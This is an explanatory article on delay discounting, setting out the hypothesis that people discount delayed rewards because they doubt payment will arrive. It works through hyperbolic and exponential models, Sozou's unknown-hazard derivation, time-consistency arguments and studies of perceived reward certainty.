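# Do people discount delayed rewards because they doubt they will arrive?

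## What delay discounting is and what the uncertainty hypothesis says

Delay discounting is the fall in a reward's present value as the wait for it grows. Psychologists, economists and biologists study it through choices between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, such as $50 now or $100 in six months. Taking the $50 is usually called impatience, but the person may instead doubt that the $100 will come. In six months the payer could forget, run out of money or break the promise, and a longer wait leaves more time for something to go wrong. The implicit-risk hypothesis is that delay lowers a reward's value because it lowers the perceived chance of payment.

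### From choices to a curve

Someone who takes $50 now over $100 in six months has shown only that the delayed $100 is worth less than $50 to them today. To find out how much less, the researcher changes the immediate amount and asks again. Suppose the same person still takes the immediate money at $45 but prefers to wait when it drops to $35. Their indifference point, the immediate amount they value as much as $100 in six months, is then somewhere around $40. Plotting the person's indifference points for several delays against time gives a discounting curve.

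Procedures for measuring discounting vary. Jiang and Dai (2021), in *Time and risk perceptions mediate the causal impact of objective delay*, had participants choose between an immediate amount and 40 Chinese yuan delayed by between one day and a year. They raised the immediate amount whenever a participant chose to wait and lowered it whenever the participant took the immediate money, until it settled within a narrow range. Takahashi, Ikeda and Hasegawa (2007), in *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*, used paper lists that set a delayed 1,000 yen against immediate amounts in steps of 25 yen. They presented the amounts once in rising and once in falling order, and averaged the two points at which a participant switched between the immediate and delayed reward.

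Other researchers have people fill in a blank with the amount that would make two rewards equally attractive, and the answers can depend heavily on the wording. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) describes a comparison in which the median respondent wanted $10,000 in thirty years to match $100 today. When the question was reversed, the median respondent thought $50 today was as good as $100 in thirty years. The first answer implies that a dollar in thirty years is worth one cent today and the second implies 50 cents, so a discount rate is hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured.

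Economists traditionally assumed exponential discounting, in which value falls by the same percentage in every unit of time:

V = A exp(-kD)

Here A is the amount of the reward, D the delay, V the present value and k the discount rate. A larger k means a faster fall. Most psychologists now prefer hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls quickly at first and then more slowly:

V = A/(1 + kD)

In the hyperbolic formula, k is one divided by the delay that halves the reward's value. *The Effects of a Single Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation Session on Impulsivity* uses this to estimate k from just five choices between half the money now and all of it later, with only the delay changing. If $100 loses half its value when delayed by four months, the hyperbolic k is 0.25 per month. An exponential curve through the same point has a k of about 0.173 per month, which means the value falls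 by about 16% with each month of delay.

| Delay of the $100 | Exponential value (k = 0.173) | Hyperbolic value (k = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $100 |
| 2 months | $71 | $67 |
| 4 months | $50 | $50 |
| 6 months | $35 | $40 |
| 12 months | $13 | $25 |
| 24 months | $2 | $14 |

The two curves also imply different behaviour as time passes. Between $50 now and $100 in six months, the hyperbolic discounter in the table takes the $50, because the delayed $100 is worth only $40. If both rewards are pushed back by a year, the $50 is worth 50/(1 + 0.25 × 12) = $12.50 today and the $100 is worth 100/(1 + 0.25 × 18) = $18.18. The person therefore plans to wait for the $100, but comes to prefer the $50 once it is less than two months away. This preference reversal cannot happen under exponential discounting with a fixed k, because the ratio between the two values depends only on the six months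 between them. As Takahashi and colleagues explain, the proportional rate of loss under the hyperbolic formula is k/(1 + kD), which shrinks with delay. In this example it is 25% a month at the start and about 6% a month after a year.

Some researchers prefer to summarize discounting with the area under the curve (AUC), which does not depend on either formula. They divide each delay by the longest one and each indifference point by the full reward, join the points with straight lines and measure the area beneath. Two points from the table, $50 at four months and $25 at twelve, are enough for an example. An immediate $100 counts as 1, so the first strip is a third wide with an average height of 0.75, and the second is two thirds wide with an average height of 0.375. Each has an area of 0.25, so the AUC is 0.5. Someone who did not discount would score 1.

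### The value of a gamble

If delay works by making a reward uncertain, then it matters how people value rewards that are uncertain for other reasons. Probability discounting is the fall in a reward's value as the odds against receiving it rise, and researchers measure it in the same way, with choices such as $50 for certain or a 50% chance of $100. The usual formula copies the hyperbolic one:

V = A/(1 + hO), where O = (1 - p)/p

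The probability of winning is p, and O is the odds against winning. If p is 0.25, O is 0.75/0.25 = 3, or an average of three losses for every win. *Comparison of probabilistic choice models in humans* recounts that the psychologist Howard Rachlin and colleagues replaced time with odds in the delay formula because they thought of an unlikely reward as a distant one, since a gambler who keeps playing waits longer for a rare win.

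The parameter h describes how heavily a person discounts a risky reward. With h = 1, a 25% chance of $100 is worth 100/(1 + 3) = $25, which is its expected value, the average payout over many plays. When h = 1, a gamble is worth its expected value at any odds, since 1 + (1 - p)/p equals 1/p and the formula reduces to V = pA. The same 25% chance of $100 is worth about $14 with h = 2 and $40 with h = 0.5. A person is risk-averse if their h is above 1 and risk-seeking if it is below 1.

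### The hypothesis, strong and weak

Johnson, Bixter and Luhmann (2020) explain in *Delay discounting and risky choice* that the longer the delay, the more chances there are for some event to prevent delivery. A competitor may eat an animal's food, or a debtor may run out of money. The strong form of the implicit-risk hypothesis says that this perceived risk is the only cause of delay discounting. People convert the delay into a probability of receiving the reward, then value the reward exactly as they would a gamble with that probability of winning. The weak form says that falling confidence in delivery is one cause among several.

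The main rival explanation is pure time preference, which means preferring a reward sooner for its own sake, even when waiting adds no risk. Suppose the person for whom $100 in six months is worth $40 values gambles at their expected value. If the strong form is right, they must think the money has a 40% chance of arriving. If they put the chance at 90%, doubt explains the fall from $100 to $90, and something else must explain the other $50. Pure time preference is the obvious candidate, though Frederick and colleagues point to others, including inflation and the expectation of being richer later, when an extra $100 will matter less.

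Experimenters have tried to remove the doubt by telling participants to treat every delayed payment as certain, but Frederick and colleagues note that it is unclear whether people do this, or even can. It may be better to study a payer whom people have little reason to distrust. Their review describes one such case. While shrinking its forces, the US military let more than 60,000 employees choose between a lump sum and a yearly annuity. Servicemen of one grade with nine years' service could take $22,283 at once or $3,714 a year for eighteen years. The annuity was worth more to anyone with a discount rate below roughly 17.5%, and the interest rate at the time was 7%, yet over half of the officers and over 90% of enlisted personnel took the lump sum. The annuity was not protected against inflation, which had been averaging 4.2%, and this explains some of the gap between the two rates. Fear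 that the government would default is unlikely to explain much of the rest, so the case is some evidence against the strong form of the hypothesis.

Even on the strong form of the hypothesis, a person can discount steeply either because they believe the reward is unlikely to arrive or because they strongly dislike risk. Someone with h = 1 who thinks payment 40% likely values the delayed $100 at $40, and so does someone with h = 2 who thinks it 57% likely. They make identical choices, although the first person doubts the payment more and the second dislikes risk more. Takahashi and colleagues call the belief "precaution" and the dislike of risk "uncertainty aversion", and they measure the two separately. Choices between gambles with stated odds reflect only the dislike of risk, because people know the odds and hardly need to trust the payer's promise to deliver later.

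In a related family of theories, people are unsure how much the reward will be worth, rather than whether it will come. *Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World* presents one such model, in which people discount a reward in proportion to its volatility, the rate at which its size changes randomly over time. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives the example of a $20 payment whose usefulness is harder to predict the later it comes, because the recipient may be ill or in debt by then. This uncertainty gives a person who dislikes risk a reason to discount the payment even if it is certain to arrive.

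### Where the idea came from

The Scottish economist John Rae linked discounting to uncertainty in 1834, while asking why some nations save more than others. He thought people in safe occupations and healthy countries are frugal, while "sailors and soldiers are prodigals", because those who may not live to enjoy their savings have little reason to save. He made a similar argument about societies without settled law and order. But Rae did not think uncertainty was the only reason people discount. He also thought that the sight of a pleasure within reach stirs a passion for it, and that almost anyone would rate a good today above the same good in twelve years even if both were equally certain to arrive.

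A century later, in 1937, Paul Samuelson proposed the version of exponential discounting that economists still use. It replaced this variety of motives with a single rate that covers every reason to care less about the future, including doubt about payment. According to Frederick and colleagues, Samuelson had strong reservations about the model, and it won acceptance largely because it was simple.

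In 1956 Alvin Mahrer had experimenters make children promises of later rewards and then keep or break them. *Delayed Gratification in Blacks*, a critical review by Banks, McQuater and colleagues, reports that the children who had experienced broken promises chose delayed rewards less often afterwards, but only when the offer came from the person who had broken them. Walter Mischel, later famous for the marshmallow test, worked in the same tradition during the 1960s. This "value-expectancy" view holds that people weigh how much they want an outcome against how likely they think it is, and that delay can lower either one. *Children's Actual Choices and Their Conception of the Wise Choice* (Nisan and Koriat, 1977) traces the claim about likelihood to Mischel's work of 1966, and the claim that waiting reduces value to a 1969 paper by Mischel, Joan Grusec and John Masters.

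Nisan and Koriat doubted that such calculation was the full explanation. They offered kindergarten children in Jerusalem one candy now or two the next day, and also asked them to guess what a "very smart" child had chosen. Of the children who answered for themselves first, 49% chose to wait, while 79% of those who answered for the smart child first said that child had waited. The smart child had the same offer from the same adult, so if doubt about tomorrow's candy had driven the children's own choices, it should have affected their guesses too. The result fits better with children giving in to temptation against their own judgement, although Nisan and Koriat concede that the children may have pictured the smart child as one who does what adults expect.

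The hypothesis took its present form in the 1980s, and Johnson and colleagues credit it to Stevenson (1986) and to Benzion, Rapoport and Yagil (1989). Benzion and colleagues argued that people add a premium to the ordinary interest rate for the risk of waiting. Their own questionnaire gave respondents a reason to add one. Respondents imagined arriving to collect money they had earned and hearing that the "financially solid" public institute was "temporarily short of funds". They then named the later sum that would make up for the delay, and their answers implied annual discount rates between 9% and 60%. Frederick and colleagues doubt that the words "financially solid" reassured anyone, and they think that correcting these data for risk, inflation and expected wealth might leave no pure time preference. About a decade after the Benzion study, the evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou showed how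 a risk of losing the reward could produce a hyperbolic curve as well as an exponential one.

### Weak self-control or reasonable distrust

How we should interpret a person's steep discount rate depends on how much of it comes from doubt. In the marshmallow test, a child can eat one marshmallow at once or wait for two, and researchers have linked longer waits to better school test scores and less drug use in later life. The common interpretation is that the children who wait have more self-control. Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin (2013), in *Rational snacking*, ask the reader to imagine a four-year-old in a crowded shelter who is used to stolen belongings and broken promises. Eating the marshmallow straight away is sensible for that child, and lessons in willpower wouldn't address the child's doubt that a second one will come.

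The same doubt applies to clinical research on people with addictions and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, who often discount steeply. Takahashi and colleagues observe that if steep discounting came only from aversion to uncertainty, clinicians should regard it as caution about the future rather than a failure of self-control.

Early studies of American consumers inferred discount rates of 17% to 20% from purchases of air conditioners and 138% from purchases of freezers, because buyers passed over efficient models that would have saved them money on electricity. Frederick and colleagues list several possible reasons, including that buyers did not believe the savings would be as large as promised. A guarantee of the savings might persuade those buyers, but it would do much less to persuade people who believe the figures and still want to keep their money now.

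## How a risk of non-payment can produce hyperbolic discounting

Doubt about a promised payment is a good reason to discount it, but it need not produce a hyperbolic curve. In the simplest model, the risk of losing the reward is the same every day, which produces exponential discounting. Sozou showed in 1998 that the curve becomes hyperbolic if the person does not know how high the risk is. Economists and psychologists have since extended his argument or derived similar curves in other ways. Their models make different predictions about whether someone who plans to wait for a larger reward will change their mind as a smaller, earlier one approaches.

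### A known, constant risk

Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, describe a blackbird that waits by a raspberry bush for the fruit to ripen. Crows eat unripe fruit too, and a flock may come before the raspberries ripen and eat them all. The hazard rate, λ, is the chance per unit of time that a reward still available disappears. For the blackbird, it is the chance per day that the crows come, given that they have not come yet.

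Suppose the hazard rate never changes and the bird knows what it is. Divide the delay D into n short steps. The berries survive each step with probability 1 - λD/n, so they survive all n steps with probability (1 - λD/n)^n. As the steps get shorter, this approaches

S(D) = exp(-λD)

where S(D) is the probability that the reward is still there after the delay. If the bird values the berries at their expected value, it multiplies the full amount A by this probability and gets V = A exp(-λD). This is exponential discounting, with the hazard rate as the discount rate.

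At a hazard of 0.01 a day, a reward has a 74% chance of lasting 30 days and about a 3% chance of lasting a year. Like any exponential discounter, the bird has no reason to reverse its preference.

If the hazard of losing the reward fell over time, the discount rate would fall too. But Dasgupta and Maskin see no particular reason to expect a falling hazard in most settings. In their example, the crows are as likely to come next week as today.

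### An unknown risk

Sozou kept the hazard constant but assumed that the person does not know its value. Someone who lends money to a stranger is in this position, since the stranger may be scrupulous or hopeless. Sozou described the person's beliefs with an exponential distribution whose mean is k:

f(λ) = (1/k) exp(-λ/k)

Under this distribution, higher hazards are less likely than lower ones. If the mean is 0.01 a day, the person thinks there is a 63% chance that the true hazard is below 0.01 and a 5% chance that it is above 0.03.

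For any particular hazard, the reward survives the delay with probability exp(-λD). The person does not know which hazard applies, so they weight each of these probabilities by how likely they think that hazard is, and add them up:

S(D) = ∫ (1/k) exp(-λ/k) exp(-λD) dλ = (1/k) ∫ exp(-λ(1/k + D)) dλ

The integral runs from zero to infinity. Since the integral of exp(-cλ) over that range is 1/c, the result is

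S(D) = (1/k) / (1/k + D) = 1/(1 + kD)

The survival probability is therefore hyperbolic. Multiplying it by the amount A gives the usual hyperbolic discounting formula, V = A/(1 + kD), where the discount rate k is now the average hazard the person expects.

| Delay | Chance of payment, hazard known to be 0.01 a day | Chance of payment, hazard unknown with mean 0.01 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.99 | 0.99 |
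| 30 days | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| 100 days | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 365 days | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 days | 0.00005 | 0.09 |

Over a month, uncertainty about the hazard hardly matters, but over a year it makes payment about eight times as likely. A simpler example shows why. If a payer is equally likely to be reliable, with a hazard of zero, or unreliable, with a hazard of 0.02 a day, the average hazard is still 0.01. After a year the unreliable payer has almost certainly defaulted, but the reliable one has not, so the overall chance of payment is about 50%. At long delays, almost all of the remaining chance of payment comes from the possibility that the hazard is low.

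A reward that has lasted a long time is therefore evidence of a low hazard. Said (2018), in *Hyperbolic discounting*, gives the example of a deal that is still alive after 80 months. The risk is probably small, so the deal will probably last until month 100 too, and there is little reason to discount heavily between those two dates. In Sozou's model, the hazard stays constant, but someone who has seen the reward survive to time t lowers their estimate of it from k to k/(1 + kt). An estimate that starts at 0.01 a day falls to 0.005 after 100 days and to about 0.002 after a year.

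### How much depends on the exponential distribution

Sozou chose a convenient distribution for the hazard, and other distributions would not have given exactly 1/(1 + kD). As *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) recounts, he showed that each set of beliefs about the hazard has its own discounting curve, which is exponential when the hazard is known with certainty.

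The discount rate falls over time under much more general conditions than the exact formula requires. *Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future* (Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko, 2017) describes the economist Martin Weitzman's result that averaging over several possible constant discount rates gives a combined rate that falls steadily towards the lowest of them. In the paper's example, the possible rates are 1%, 2% and 3%, all equally likely. The combined rate starts at 2%, is about 1.4% after 100 periods and approaches 1% in the far future.

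The gamma distribution, which includes Sozou's as a special case, shows what the amount of uncertainty does to the curve. Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, uses it for beliefs about the hazard. With a mean hazard of k, the survival probability can be written

S(D) = 1/(1 + kD/n)^n

where a larger n means that the person is more confident about the hazard. Sozou's formula is the case n = 1. With n = 4 and a mean hazard of 0.01 a day, the chance of payment after a year is about 7%, between the 22% and 3% in the table. As n grows without limit, the curve becomes exponential. A person who knows a payer well should thus discount that payer's promises almost exponentially, and a stranger's more hyperbolically.

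Attitudes to risk fit into the model easily. Sozou assumed that people value a delayed reward at its expected value, but Takahashi and colleagues allow for people who do not. If the chance of payment is 1/(1 + kD), the odds against payment are simply kD. Putting these odds into the probability-discounting formula gives

V = A/(1 + hkD)

where h, as before, is how heavily the person discounts risky rewards. The curve is still hyperbolic, but its discount rate is now the expected hazard multiplied by h.

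### Would a person who learns change their mind?

The person in the earlier example, who had a hyperbolic k of 0.25 per month, chose $50 now over $100 in six months but planned to wait for the $100 when both payments were a year further off. In Sozou's model, whether they later switch to the $50 depends on what they learn in the meantime.

In that model, the person plans to wait because they see a 25% chance of receiving the $50 after twelve months and an 18% chance of receiving the $100 after eighteen. If a year passes and neither promise has been broken, the person learns that the payer is more reliable than they feared, and their estimate of the hazard drops from 0.25 to 0.25/(1 + 0.25 × 12) = 0.0625 per month. The chance that the $100 will arrive in another six months is now 1/(1 + 0.0625 × 6) = 73%. That makes it worth $72.73, more than the $50 available immediately, so the person still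 waits.

This is not a quirk of the numbers. Let the smaller reward come at time t and the larger one d later. When the person makes the plan, the chance that the larger reward will last until its date, given that it lasts until t, is

S(t + d)/S(t) = (1 + kt)/(1 + k(t + d))

At time t they use the updated hazard k/(1 + kt), and the chance of surviving a further d is

1/(1 + kd/(1 + kt)) = (1 + kt)/(1 + k(t + d))

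The two are equal. When the person made the plan, they already allowed for what they would know at time t if the rewards were still available, so reaching t gives them no reason to change it.

Sozou's model does, however, explain why people choose $50 over $100 when the $50 is available today and choose the $100 when both rewards are a year further off. People consider these two offers at the same time, so they have not yet seen how the payer behaves over the first year. Dasgupta and Maskin say that researchers use "hyperbolic discounting" to mean both a difference between choices with short and long delays and a change in one choice as time passes. Sozou's model explains only the difference between short and long delays.

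For the second, people would have to estimate the hazard afresh with each offer. If the person in the example treated the choice at the end of the year as a new deal with an unknown payer, they would go back to a hazard of 0.25 per month, value the $100 at $40 and take the $50. But they would ignore a year of evidence and give up an expected $72.73 for $50. A trader could also exploit them by charging a small fee to exchange the $50 for the later $100, and another fee a year later to exchange it back.

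Dasgupta and Maskin go further in their objection to Sozou, using an example from Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin. In February, people choose between seven hours of tax work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. Most would pick April 1, but as the date approaches they want to put the work off. Dasgupta and Maskin argue that Sozou's model predicts "just the opposite", a growing determination to do the work on April 1, because the longer the chore goes without being cancelled, for instance by Congress repealing the tax, the lower the estimated hazard of cancellation becomes.

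Dasgupta and Maskin are right that the model does not predict procrastination, but the calculation above does not show that the person becomes more determined either. The person's preference should stay the same. They accept that a hazard known to be falling leaves the preference unchanged, and Sozou's survival probabilities are the same as those from a known hazard that falls as k/(1 + kD).

### Whether this makes hyperbolic discounting rational

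Said presents Sozou's argument as a reason to think that hyperbolic discounting "might be rational after all". A person who is unsure of the hazard should indeed have a discount rate that falls with delay. But that does not make it rational to abandon a plan when the only change is that its date is closer.

In a later paper, *Time Consistency* (2015), the economist Yoram Halevy separates stationarity from time consistency. Preferences are stationary if adding the same delay to two rewards never changes which one a person prefers. They are time consistent if the person ranks the same two dated rewards the same way whenever they are asked. They are time invariant if they depend only on how far away the rewards are, not on the calendar date. Any two of these properties imply the third. Researchers often assume time invariance without mentioning it, and then treat a failure of stationarity as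 proof of inconsistency.

People's preferences stop being time invariant as they learn about a payer. Someone who refused to wait six months at the start will accept the same wait from the same payer a year later, so they can be time consistent without having stationary preferences. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds some intuitive appeal in time consistency as a standard for choice but none in stationarity. On that view, most experiments said to show irrational discounting test the wrong property, because participants are asked about short and long delays on a single day.

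Hyperbolic discounting can also be rational for people who are unsure of their own future discount rates, as Farmer and Geanakoplos show in *Hyperbolic Discounting is Rational*. Said explains that the discount rate in their model drifts unpredictably, and that the hyperbolic form appears only at long delays. Over short delays the rate is fairly certain, so discounting is close to exponential. The model may matter for environmental decisions over centuries, but it does little to explain why people discount a payment so steeply over the first few weeks.

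### Adding pure time preference

Sozou's theory is a strong form of the implicit-risk hypothesis. Omar Azfar published a weaker version in 1999. According to Halevy, Azfar kept the unknown constant hazard and added pure time preference at a constant rate. With Sozou's exponential beliefs, and ρ as the rate of pure time preference, this gives

V = A exp(-ρD)/(1 + kD)

The total discount rate at delay D is ρ + k/(1 + kD). If k is 0.01 a day and ρ is 0.001, the rate starts at 1.1% a day, falls to about 0.3% after a year and never goes below 0.1%. In Sozou's version, the rate falls towards zero. A person who became certain of payment would stop discounting altogether in Sozou's version, whereas in Azfar's they would go on discounting exponentially at the rate ρ.

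Azfar's person is time consistent, like Sozou's. But Azfar noted that the person would not be time consistent if they were unsure of the right discount rate, as in Weitzman's work, instead of the hazard. The person learns something about the hazard when a reward could have disappeared but didn't, whereas they learn nothing about the right discount rate just because time passes. Each day they therefore average over the possible rates with the same beliefs as before.

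### Uncertain lifetimes

In a 2005 paper, Halevy proves that a person who updates their beliefs correctly is time consistent if and only if their pure time preference is exponential. This holds whether or not the hazard is constant, and does not depend on Sozou's particular distribution. Halevy uses "uncertain lifetime" to cover both the death of the recipient and a broken promise.

If a reward survives to time t, the person divides its original chance of surviving to each later date by its original chance of reaching t. Dividing every chance by the same number leaves the ratio between the chances for any two later dates unchanged. Pure time preference instead depends on the delay from the present, which shrinks as time passes, so the ratio between the weights on two dates stays constant only if the discount function is exponential.

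Halevy also proves that a time-consistent person discounts at a falling rate if and only if the hazard they expect is falling. In his most extreme example, some promises are always kept and the rest never are. Suppose 20% of promises are worthless and the person has no pure time preference. They discount every delayed reward by 20%, however long the delay. They therefore prefer $100 now to $110 in a year, which is worth only $88 to them, but prefer $110 in eleven years (worth $88) to $100 in ten (worth $80). If the $100 does arrive in ten years, they know the promise was honest and are still willing to wait another year for the $110.

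This explanation is harder to apply when the hazard is death, because the risk of dying rises with age from adolescence on, which should make people discount at a rising rate. Halevy answers that people do not know how frail they are. As they survive, they learn that they are probably robust, and this can outweigh the effect of ageing. In his model, each person's risk of death grows exponentially with age at rate b. If people's beliefs about their own frailty follow an exponential distribution, the hazard they expect falls only if its starting value is greater than b.

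That condition is demanding. If the risk of death doubles every eight years, as it roughly does for much of adult life, b is about 0.09 a year, and a young person would have to start by expecting an annual risk of dying of about 9%. A more spread-out set of beliefs would relax the condition. Halevy cites some support from surveys in which people estimate their chance of reaching a certain age quite accurately but overestimate their chance of surviving from that age to an older one.

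Mortality is also too small a risk to explain measured discount rates. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) note in *Why wait?* that it predicts rates ten to a hundred times lower than those found in humans and animals. Broken promises and lost opportunities would have to account for the rest.

### Rewards that may come early

Dasgupta and Maskin wanted to explain why plans change, so they made the timing of the reward uncertain. Their blackbird can watch a raspberry bush or a more nourishing blackberry bush that will probably ripen later. Either crop may ripen ahead of its expected date. If V is the value of the fruit, T its expected date, q the chance per unit of time that it ripens early and r the hazard from crows, the fruit is worth

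V [∫ q exp(-rt) dt + (1 - qT) exp(-rT)]

with the integral running from 0 to T. The first part is the value of the chance that the fruit ripens early, and the second is the value of getting it on the expected date.

Suppose the crows' hazard rate is 0.1 a day and each crop has a 5% chance of ripening on any given day before its expected date. The raspberries contain 100 calories and are due on day 5, while the blackberries contain 140 and are due on day 10. At the start, the raspberries have an expected value of 65 calories and the blackberries 70, so the bird prefers the blackberries. If neither has ripened after four days and no crows have come, the expected values are 91 for the raspberries and 87.5 for the blackberries, so the bird now does better by switching to the raspberries.

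At the start, the blackberries appealed to the bird in large part because they might ripen well before day 10. Each day without ripe fruit reduces that chance. The raspberries' chance of ripening early also falls, but this matters less because they are nearly due. Without any chance of early ripening, the bird in this example would have preferred the raspberries from the beginning.

The change of mind is rational here, so the bird would not want to prevent it. Yet people do restrict their own future choices, for example by putting money in Christmas savings accounts that they cannot easily draw on. Dasgupta and Maskin explain this by supposing that evolution has given animals urges suited to the uncertainty they usually face. In an unusual situation where rewards never come early, the urge to switch leads them to choose badly, and they may learn to block it.

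Dasgupta and Maskin find support in experiments on pigeons by Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green and by George Ainslie. In their simplified account, a pigeon chose between a small portion of food early and a larger one later, and could change its choice afterwards. It could also peck a key that prevented it from switching. Few pigeons used this key often at first. Those that came to use it regularly were mostly pigeons that had often chosen the larger portion and then switched to the smaller.

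The results fit the theory well, but they would also fit an animal that simply discounts hyperbolically and learns from experience. A better test would measure how often food comes early for different species. Dasgupta and Maskin's conditions can fail, for instance when the smaller reward might arrive early but the larger one cannot. A species that usually faces such choices should show no reversals of this kind.

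### Constant risk and a distorted sense of time

It is also possible to get a hyperbolic curve without any uncertainty about the hazard. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that people may expect a constant hazard but perceive time logarithmically, so that each extra day feels shorter than the one before. If perceived time is a ln(1 + bD), where a and b are constants, the chance of payment becomes

S(D) = exp(-λa ln(1 + bD)) = (1 + bD)^(-λa)

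When λa equals 1, the discount function is the ordinary hyperbola with k = b. If b is 0.01 a day, a year feels only about six times as long as a month, so the person expects fewer mishaps in a year than its actual length would imply.

The formula is the same as the one for gamma-distributed beliefs, with λa in place of n and b in place of k/n, so a discounting curve alone cannot show whether someone is unsure of the hazard or perceives long delays as compressed. The two explanations differ about what happens as time passes. If people always perceive time from the present, a six-month wait will feel just as long next year as it does now. The person already knows the hazard and has nothing to learn, so they will abandon their plan when the smaller reward comes near. The logarithmic account also implies that anything that alters the perception of time should alter discounting. Takahashi and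 colleagues mention that addictive drugs that act on dopamine have large effects on time perception.

Dislike of risk can have a similar effect. If the hazard is constant at λ and people value gambles by the probability-discounting formula, a delayed reward is worth A/(1 + h(exp(λD) - 1)). With h = 2 and a hazard of 0.01 a day, the discount rate starts at 2% a day, is about 1.2% after 100 days and never falls below 1%. Someone who is neutral towards risk would discount exponentially, and someone who likes it would discount at a rising rate, but in Sozou's model the curve is hyperbolic whatever the person's attitude to risk. Probability weighting, in which people give stated odds too much or too little weight, can also produce a falling rate from a constant hazard.

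In *A theory of anticipated surprise for understanding risky intertemporal choices*, Chan and Toyoizumi (2025) develop a more detailed theory of this kind. They assume that people imagine the waiting period step by step, with the same small chance of losing the reward at each step. Each step brings a mild good surprise if the reward survives and a severe bad one if it does not. Bad surprises count for more than good ones, and anticipating them lowers the reward's value further. The resulting curve stays close to a hyperbola over a wide range of delays and becomes almost exponential at very long ones. Chan and Toyoizumi chose one of their functions partly because it fits hyperbolic data, so the theory's fit to such data is weaker evidence for it. But they also show that the discount rate would still fall with longer delays if they replaced that function with an exponential one.

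### Telling the models apart

| Model | How the discount rate changes with delay | Does the person keep a plan to wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Known, constant hazard | Stays the same | Yes |
| Sozou: unknown hazard | Falls towards zero | Yes, if they learn from the reward's survival |
| Azfar: unknown hazard and pure time preference | Falls to the rate of pure time preference | Yes, if they learn |
| Dasgupta and Maskin: uncertain timing | Depends on the chance of early arrival | No, and switching can pay |
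| Constant hazard and logarithmic time | Falls towards zero | No |
| Constant hazard and aversion to bad surprises | Falls, then levels off | No |

A researcher has to ask the same people twice to test the last column. Halevy did this for his 2015 paper with economics students who met every week, so that collecting a later payment took no extra effort. In the main experiment, students chose between $100 at once and amounts from $99 to $110 a week later, then made the same choice with both payments four weeks further away. They also made these choices with a tenth of the money. Four weeks later, they chose again between immediate payment and a week's delay. Halevy tried to build trust, and some of the students saw classmates receive their money before the second round.

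A student who fits Sozou's model would ask for more to wait a week from today than to wait a week starting four weeks from now, and would give the second answer again once the four weeks had passed. More than half of the 117 students in the main experiment and 59 in a follow-up were time consistent, meaning that they gave the same answer again when the date arrived. About a quarter of these consistent students did not have stationary preferences, meaning that they had first asked for different amounts for the two waits. Roughly one student in eight was therefore consistent in the way the model allows, though some of them may have asked for more for the later wait, which is the opposite of what the model predicts. About half of the inconsistent students had stationary preferences, so a bias towards immediate rewards cannot explain their changes of mind.

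Halevy names implicit risk and unexpected needs for cash as possible sources of these patterns. A student who has to pay for a repair in week four may want the money at once, even if they trust the experimenter. The delays were also short and the payer was unusually trustworthy, so participants had less reason to doubt they would be paid than people do with most real promises.

Choices about uncertain dates are harder to reconcile with any model based on expected value. With a hyperbolic k of 0.25 per month, $100 in six months is worth $40. An equal chance of receiving it in two months or in ten is worth about $48, because getting the money four months earlier adds more value than getting it four months later takes away. The person in Sozou's model should therefore prefer the uncertain date, and so should anyone who values rewards at their expected value and either discounts exponentially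 or perceives time logarithmically. Yet Chan and Toyoizumi report that people in experiments generally prefer the fixed date. Their model predicts this because learning that the reward will come late is another bad surprise.

*A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* describes two explanations of the hyperbola that don't involve risk. The first is simple interest. If $1 invested today earns simple interest at rate k, it grows to 1 + kD dollars after a delay D, so a dollar received after that delay is worth 1/(1 + kD) dollars today. The second is that an animal may compare rewards by how much food they yield per minute. If even an immediate reward takes a short time m to collect, this comparison also produces a hyperbola, with k equal to 1/m.

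A hyperbolic curve is thus weak evidence that people doubt they will be paid. Researchers could learn more by asking people how likely they think payment is at each delay and comparing the answers with their choices. Even a close match could mislead, because Takahashi and colleagues suggest that the perceived length of a delay may affect doubt and discounting separately. Someone to whom a year feels very long would then doubt the payment more and value it less, without the doubt causing the lower value.

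## What people say about their chances of being paid later

The most direct way to find out whether people doubt a delayed payment is to ask them. In *Question-based assessments of delay discounting*, Patak and Reynolds (2007) had 24 adolescents make a series of choices between $10 after a delay and less money at once. They honoured one randomly selected choice, which gave participants a reason to answer truthfully. Nothing in the questions suggested that the $10 might not arrive. Straight after choosing, participants rated how certain they were that they would receive the delayed money.

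Participants were less certain they would be paid when the delay was longer. Those who felt less certain also tended to discount more steeply, with a correlation of 0.55. Patak and Reynolds concluded that people "automatically" treat delayed rewards as uncertain in this kind of task. That goes a little beyond the data, since the participants only expressed doubt when asked about it.

The correlation is also imprecise. With 24 people, its 95% interval runs from about 0.19 to 0.78. Squaring those limits shows that doubt and discounting might share anywhere from 4% to 61% of their variation. Later studies mostly found weaker correlations. Białaszek, Marcowski and Cox (2017), in *Differences in Delay, but not Probability Discounting, in Current Smokers, E-cigarette Users*, found a correlation of 0.38 among 90 Polish students. Downey, Alvarez and colleagues, in *Perceived reward certainty in the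 assessment of delay discounting*, found correlations between 0.14 and 0.39 among 283 American adults, depending on how they summarized the ratings.

Correlations like these are hard to interpret because even the strong form of the implicit-risk hypothesis does not predict a perfect correlation. People's discount rates also depend on how heavily they discount risky rewards (h), and errors in measuring doubt or discounting weaken the correlation further. The weak form also predicts a positive correlation, so finding one does not help to decide between the two forms. A more informative test is whether people's doubts are large enough to account for how much they discount.

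### Do smokers doubt more?

Patak and Reynolds asked whether people with addictions, who often discount steeply, are reacting to the delay itself or to uncertainty about the reward. Reynolds, Patak and Shroff soon studied the same question in adolescent smokers. According to Białaszek and colleagues, the smokers in that 2007 study rated delayed rewards as less certain than nonsmokers did and discounted them more steeply, though the differences were small.

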